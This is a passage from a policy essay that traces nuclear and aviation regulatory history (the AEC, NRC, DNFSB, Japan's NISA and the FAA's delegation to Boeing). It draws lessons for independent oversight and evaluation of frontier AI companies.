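The committee's staff also considered giving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. That argument helped keep the AEC from being split up for another 17 years, and people now make much the same argument for relying on AI companies' expertise.

### The cooling tests

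By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that a melted core might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho simulated a burst pipe using an electrically heated model core. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

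The model was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a working reactor in other ways, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. But it was a serious warning, and the AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the Joint Committee. The warning came at an awkward time, when electricity companies wanted faster licensing and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder reactor. The AEC had already diverted money to breeder projects from research on this kind of accident.

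The AEC acted on the results in June 1971 by issuing interim rules that would force some plants to run at lower power. The public hearings that followed took 135 days and exposed disagreements among the agency's own experts.

A private company could have hidden such a result just as easily, but its regulator might eventually have demanded it, whereas here the regulator was hiding it.

The AEC lost credibility on other subjects in the same years. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory it funded, estimated in 1969 that its radiation limits would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the full permitted dose. Most specialists thought the two had greatly exaggerated the risk, but the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of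 the Act". The next year, the agency was embarrassed over its plan to bury nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine, after objections from the state geologist and other scientists proved well founded.

By then even honest reassurances had become much less convincing. A college student who heard a radiation expert from a national laboratory debate a critic of the Atomic Energy Commission thought the expert sounded good, but added, "we can't believe him. He works for the government."

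### The split of 1974

James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, told the industry that the AEC would now act mainly as "a referee serving the public interest". This did not satisfy the critics, because the AEC still promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. According to the NRC's summary of its own history, they called these two roles a conflict of interest.

People on both sides of the nuclear debate came to support separating regulation from development, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Critics wanted stricter regulation, and Nixon, facing an energy crisis, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and probably do it faster. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC on 11 October 1974, and its two successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration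 took over development until it became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The development agency got most of the scientists. A 1974 U.S. Senate report describes the transfer of the AEC's "extensive technical staff and national laboratories" to it. The NRC got the AEC's regulatory staff, including about 200 inspectors, and had a much clearer duty. Walker and Wellock conclude that the NRC's safety judgements were less likely than the AEC's to lose out to the wish to build reactors.

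Separation did not prevent a serious accident. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the signs, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the NRC gave the public a confused account of the danger. Removing the NRC's conflict of interest had not led it to recognize the importance of operator training and small equipment failures, and it focused on both far more after the accident.

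### Resident inspectors

The NRC had a legal right to enter nuclear plants, but its inspectors at first spent only about a quarter of their time there. They worked from regional offices, and at the plants they read a lot of records and watched relatively little work, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a 1983 report by GAO, Congress's auditors. In 1978 the NRC stationed the first 20 full-time inspectors at plants. The accident at Three Mile Island sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had a full-time inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

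The NRC says it had about 150 resident inspectors by 2022, at least two at each plant. They visit control rooms, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns directly from plant employees. At OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo Research may speak freely only to employees the company has approved.

An inspector who works at one plant for years may become too friendly with its staff. The NRC therefore discourages its inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees, requires them to disclose existing relationships, and moves them after at most seven years. When GAO examined the programme, the limit was five years, though the NRC had not yet enforced it.

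GAO advised against requiring inspectors to move between plants. Inspectors told GAO they needed one to two years to get to know a plant, so a five-year limit would make them less effective for 20% to 40% of each posting. Moving would also cost each inspector an average of $7,700 and might lead experienced inspectors to leave. When the programme began and the NRC reassigned regional inspectors to plants, the share of reactor inspectors leaving each year rose from 3.5% to 17%. GAO preferred cheaper checks, such as changing an inspector's supervisor every three years or sending the inspector to another plant for a couple of weeks.

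The NRC had not found loss of objectivity among its inspectors to be a significant problem. Canada, which had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without moving them, reported no cases. This is only weak evidence of impartiality, because GAO considered the NRC's tests of objectivity limited, and an inspector who has grown lenient will rarely notice it. Still, the inspectors had an advantage over METR and Transluce because they did not need the plant owner's permission to stay or return.

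Embedded evaluators in AI have the opposite problem, which is too little time. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, and METR had 11 weeks at Anthropic. Evaluators are unlikely to become too friendly with the staff in that time, but they may leave before they know what to look for.

### Plants that the government ran for itself

The 1954 Act required private reactors to have licences but exempted the government's weapons plants. The AEC and later the Department of Energy ran these plants through contractors, set the safety rules, and judged whether the plants were safe. Advisers could warn the agencies but not compel them to act. In 1948, for example, a panel told the AEC that its methods of disposing of nuclear waste, if continued for decades, would present "the gravest of problems".

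Offenhauer shows how licensing gradually separated commercial nuclear plants from weapons plants. A licensing decision needs a standard that the agency can defend in public, staff to apply it, and a hearing at which outsiders can object. Commercial plants got all three, while weapons plants continued to operate in secret. The expert panel on reactor safety accepted early military reactors that had remote sites and filters instead of containment buildings, but later called for containment at commercial plants.

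By 1989 the government had shut down all its major weapons production facilities for safety reasons. Millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste sat in tanks, and contamination had spread through soil and groundwater. Some of the difference from commercial plants was unavoidable, since the weapons plants were older and did more dangerous work, often under wartime pressure. But they probably would have accumulated less waste if a licensing board had been able to close them.

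In 1988, after the Chernobyl disaster and revelations about the plants, Congress created an outside overseer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). It gave the board five expert members and the power to investigate but not to give orders. Some policymakers had worried that a full regulator would cause so much delay and expense that it amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The energy secretary must answer the board's formal recommendations but may reject them. The secretary remains "operator and regulator" of the plants, in the words of the DNFSB's *Our Mission and History*.

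In the DNFSB's first two decades, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation it made. This suggests that a respected adviser with a right to a public answer can achieve a lot. It may also mean that the board avoided recommending anything a secretary was likely to refuse. The board commissioned Offenhauer's study, so the study's praise of the board calls for some caution. In its own report, the board argued that Congress had been right not to create a regulator, because delays could harm national security. That may be true, but it is very hard for outsiders to check because the evidence is classified.

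The board also depends on politicians to appoint its members, so a president can take away its main power, issuing formal recommendations, by leaving seats empty. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when it fell to two members (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025). By late October only one remained (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). After a year without a quorum, the board could no longer issue formal recommendations, according to The Spokesman-Review. Its staff continued to examine plants, including a plutonium facility at Los Alamos (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025).

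### Japan before Fukushima

Japan's nuclear plants belonged to private companies, but their regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The official Investigation Committee on the 2011 Fukushima disaster describes the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), as a body of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. A NISA official who wanted to close a reactor therefore worked for a ministry that had an interest in keeping it open.

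After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese parliament appointed its own ten-member inquiry, which held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inquiry concluded that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reports the inquiry's view that long-standing collusion set the stage for a preventable disaster. A later review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) quotes the inquiry's criticism of TEPCO's great influence over government regulators.

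NISA's place in the ministry gave it a conflict of interest regardless of what TEPCO did. TEPCO's influence also led to regulatory capture. The two problems can reinforce each other, because a regulator has less reason to resist a company when its own ministry wants the plants to run. Japan moved nuclear regulation out of the ministry in 2012.

The American AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department and has to promote innovation as well as test models. Even without White House influence, its position would resemble NISA's more than the NRC's.

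### Boeing employees as the government's inspectors

Civil aviation shows how a private industry can retain much of the expertise even when its regulator has strong legal powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, because it has far too few engineers to do it all. Boeing, for example, pays the employees who do this work, but they are supposed to represent the FAA while doing it.

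Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused a new flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had withheld a simulator test result from the FAA, airlines and pilots. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

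The committee found several cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had not told the agency about possible safety problems. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the simulator result, so part of the fault lay in the rules.

More FAA engineers would have helped only if their managers had listened to them. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The House report lists both the conflicts of interest in delegation and Boeing's influence over senior FAA managers among the causes, as Fortune (2020) noted.

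The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, did not accept that the whole system was broken, though he told Congress in December 2019 that it could improve, according to Good Morning America. The safety record supports his view, since flying had become extremely safe during decades of delegation. But airliner crashes are public, investigators recover the flight recorders, and any country can ground a type of aircraft. After the second crash, China grounded the plane two days before the United States. A company's employees might be equally reluctant to report problems with an AI model, but the mistakes could be much harder to trace.

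### Whether public development removes the conflict

People who favour public development can point to real advantages. A government has no shares to sell and no quarterly results to protect. It can give its overseers a legal right to enter every building, and it can train them in its own laboratories.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had a programme to promote, the nuclear weapons plants had production targets, and the ministry that housed Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had an energy policy. These interests affected judgement without anyone taking a bribe or owning shares. Oversight was weaker at the weapons plants, where the state was owner, operator and regulator, than at private reactors. The cases suggest that public development moves the conflict of interest inside the government, where a minister or general may have more power than a chief executive to silence a critic.

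The US Navy is an important exception. The AEC also supervised the Navy's programme for nuclear-powered submarines and ships, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme, insisted on rigorous testing, training and written standards. Offenhauer credits the programme with much of the commercial industry's engineering discipline. The Navy had a strong interest in safety because its crews lived beside the reactors and it could have lost a submarine and the whole programme in an accident. So a state can oversee itself well, but this seems to depend on whether those in charge care about the people who would be harmed.

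A state monopoly also makes dissent riskier. A nuclear weapons scientist had one possible employer and needed a clearance to work for it, whereas an engineer who falls out with OpenAI can try Anthropic or Google. In 1954 the AEC withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime Los Alamos laboratory and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The official grounds were security, but other scientists could reasonably have concluded that disagreeing was dangerous. Even so, Gofman and Tamplin publicly criticised the AEC while working at a laboratory it funded.

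The people who finally forced change at the AEC were mostly outsiders: members of Congress, judges, state officials, university scientists and campaigners. Many of them learned what they knew from licensing hearings for private reactors. The weapons plants needed no licences, so they held no such hearings.

### The American separation since 2025

Some of the separation that Congress achieved in 1974 is now being reversed. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, an executive order has directed the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, a job Congress had taken away from the regulator.

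In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, questioned the changes. They supported more efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had considered the combined effect of revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They also asked for every formal objection by NRC staff. *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026) reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy and argued that rising demand for power requires regulators to act faster.

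In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents need no particular cause to dismiss the heads of agencies run by several commissioners (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but the dissenting justices named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies at risk. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power should answer to the president, and through the president to voters. That principle is reasonable for most of government, but in nuclear safety it lets a president who wants more reactors remove the people who judge whether they are safe.

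The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's development work, has also begun to approve some private reactors itself. NPR (2026) reported that the department's rules used to apply mainly to a few reactors on government property, but that its pilot programme also covers reactors built elsewhere. Officials rewrote the safety rules and shared them with the ten companies in the programme. The public did not know the new rules existed until NPR (2026) obtained copies, and the department then published them.

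The Department of Energy (DOE) says its process is fundamentally similar to that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and suits prototypes better. But in April 2026 the NRC proposed not to re-examine safety questions that the DOE had already settled, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs*. Newsroom America (2026) lists a final rule in October on the use of the DOE's analyses and test data. Avoiding duplicate reviews saves time, but it also means that commercial licensing could rely on a safety judgement by the agency promoting the reactor.

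### What nuclear regulators had that AI overseers lack

Nuclear regulators could draw on expertise developed in government. Government laboratories had built the first reactors, the Navy trained engineers, and Congress exempted the AEC from many of the usual federal hiring limits. Some of today's resident inspectors came from the Navy. AI has no comparable public source of trained staff, so the British institute recruits from the companies it tests. Building that expertise in government would take years. Even nuclear expertise was scarce at first, as the 1957 objection to a separate regulator shows.

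A company also needed a permit from the AEC to build a reactor, and then a licence to load fuel, which the AEC granted once it was satisfied that the finished plant was safe. The closest equivalents in AI would be one approval before a large training run and another before anyone, including the company's own staff, used the model. The United States does not require frontier AI companies to get either approval.

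The Detroit case shows a weakness of granting permission in two steps. The companies had spent $8 million before the AEC voted on the permit, and each further dollar would have made a later refusal more painful. A regulator would face the same problem if it let a company spend billions on training a model before deciding whether the company could use it.

Nuclear overseers could also account for the material by weighing it and comparing the result with the records. Fuel is scarce and hard to make, and in the early years the government owned all of it. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. A government could count the chips used to train models, but the count would not show what a company had trained on them or how the model behaved.

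AI's lack of firm safety standards is less unusual. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also had to judge each application separately. The chairman of its expert panel told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Standards improved partly because licensing required written reasons for each decision.

### Publicly run AI

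Some people want governments to develop advanced AI themselves. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Others propose a shared international laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. The two proposals compare quite differently on the five points.

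| Point | National project | Shared international laboratory | State as a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the knowledge | Cleared staff, probably at contractors | The laboratory and its visiting scientists | The company |
| Who pays | One country's taxpayers | Member governments | The state, alongside other customers |
| Who can refuse access | The agency in charge | Member governments, under its founding treaty | The company, within the contract |
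| What secrecy protects | Classified information | Whatever members agree to restrict | Trade secrets and classified uses |
| Who can stop the work | The president and legislature | Members, if enough of them agree | The company; the state can stop buying |

A national project would probably hire the present companies, as the Manhattan Project hired DuPont. The same engineers would do much of the same work, but outsiders such as METR could lose even the limited access they have now. The project's purpose from the start would be to race China, much as the Atomic Energy Commission began in a race with the Soviet Union. If Congress funded such a project, it could avoid repeating the history of the weapons plants by creating a separate regulator at the start, with cleared inspectors on site and the power to halt a training run.

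A laboratory shared by several governments seems better for oversight because its members would want to watch one another, and a scientist who fell out with one government could turn to another. But all the members would want the laboratory to succeed, and they might find it hard to agree to stop. CERN has an easier task because its results have little direct military use, whereas members of an AI laboratory might start withholding information from each other as soon as its models became useful for cyberattacks.

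Neither design would remove private AI companies unless governments also banned or bought them. A smaller public effort, such as a laboratory that trained its own models and lent staff to regulators, could still supply expertise that overseers now have to get from industry. It would need to be separate from those regulators, or they would be judging their colleagues' models.

### The state as a customer

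Governments already buy AI from the companies they oversee. This gives them some power, because a buyer can demand tests that a regulator without legal authority can only request. Rickover got high standards from private contractors this way. A large government contract could require the company to give outside evaluators access and let them publish their findings.

A government that buys AI also wants the product to work, and may be reluctant to wait another six months for testing. In its dispute with Anthropic, for example, the Pentagon was the buyer and asked for fewer limits. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for the government's voluntary testing, but the agency also spies on foreign computer networks and has obvious uses for a model that is good at breaking into them.

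Classified contracts can add state secrecy to the company's own. An evaluator might then need permission from both the company and a government agency to publish a finding about the model. Governments could reduce this problem by having a body outside the purchasing agency test the model before the sale, and by publishing at least the test's result and date.
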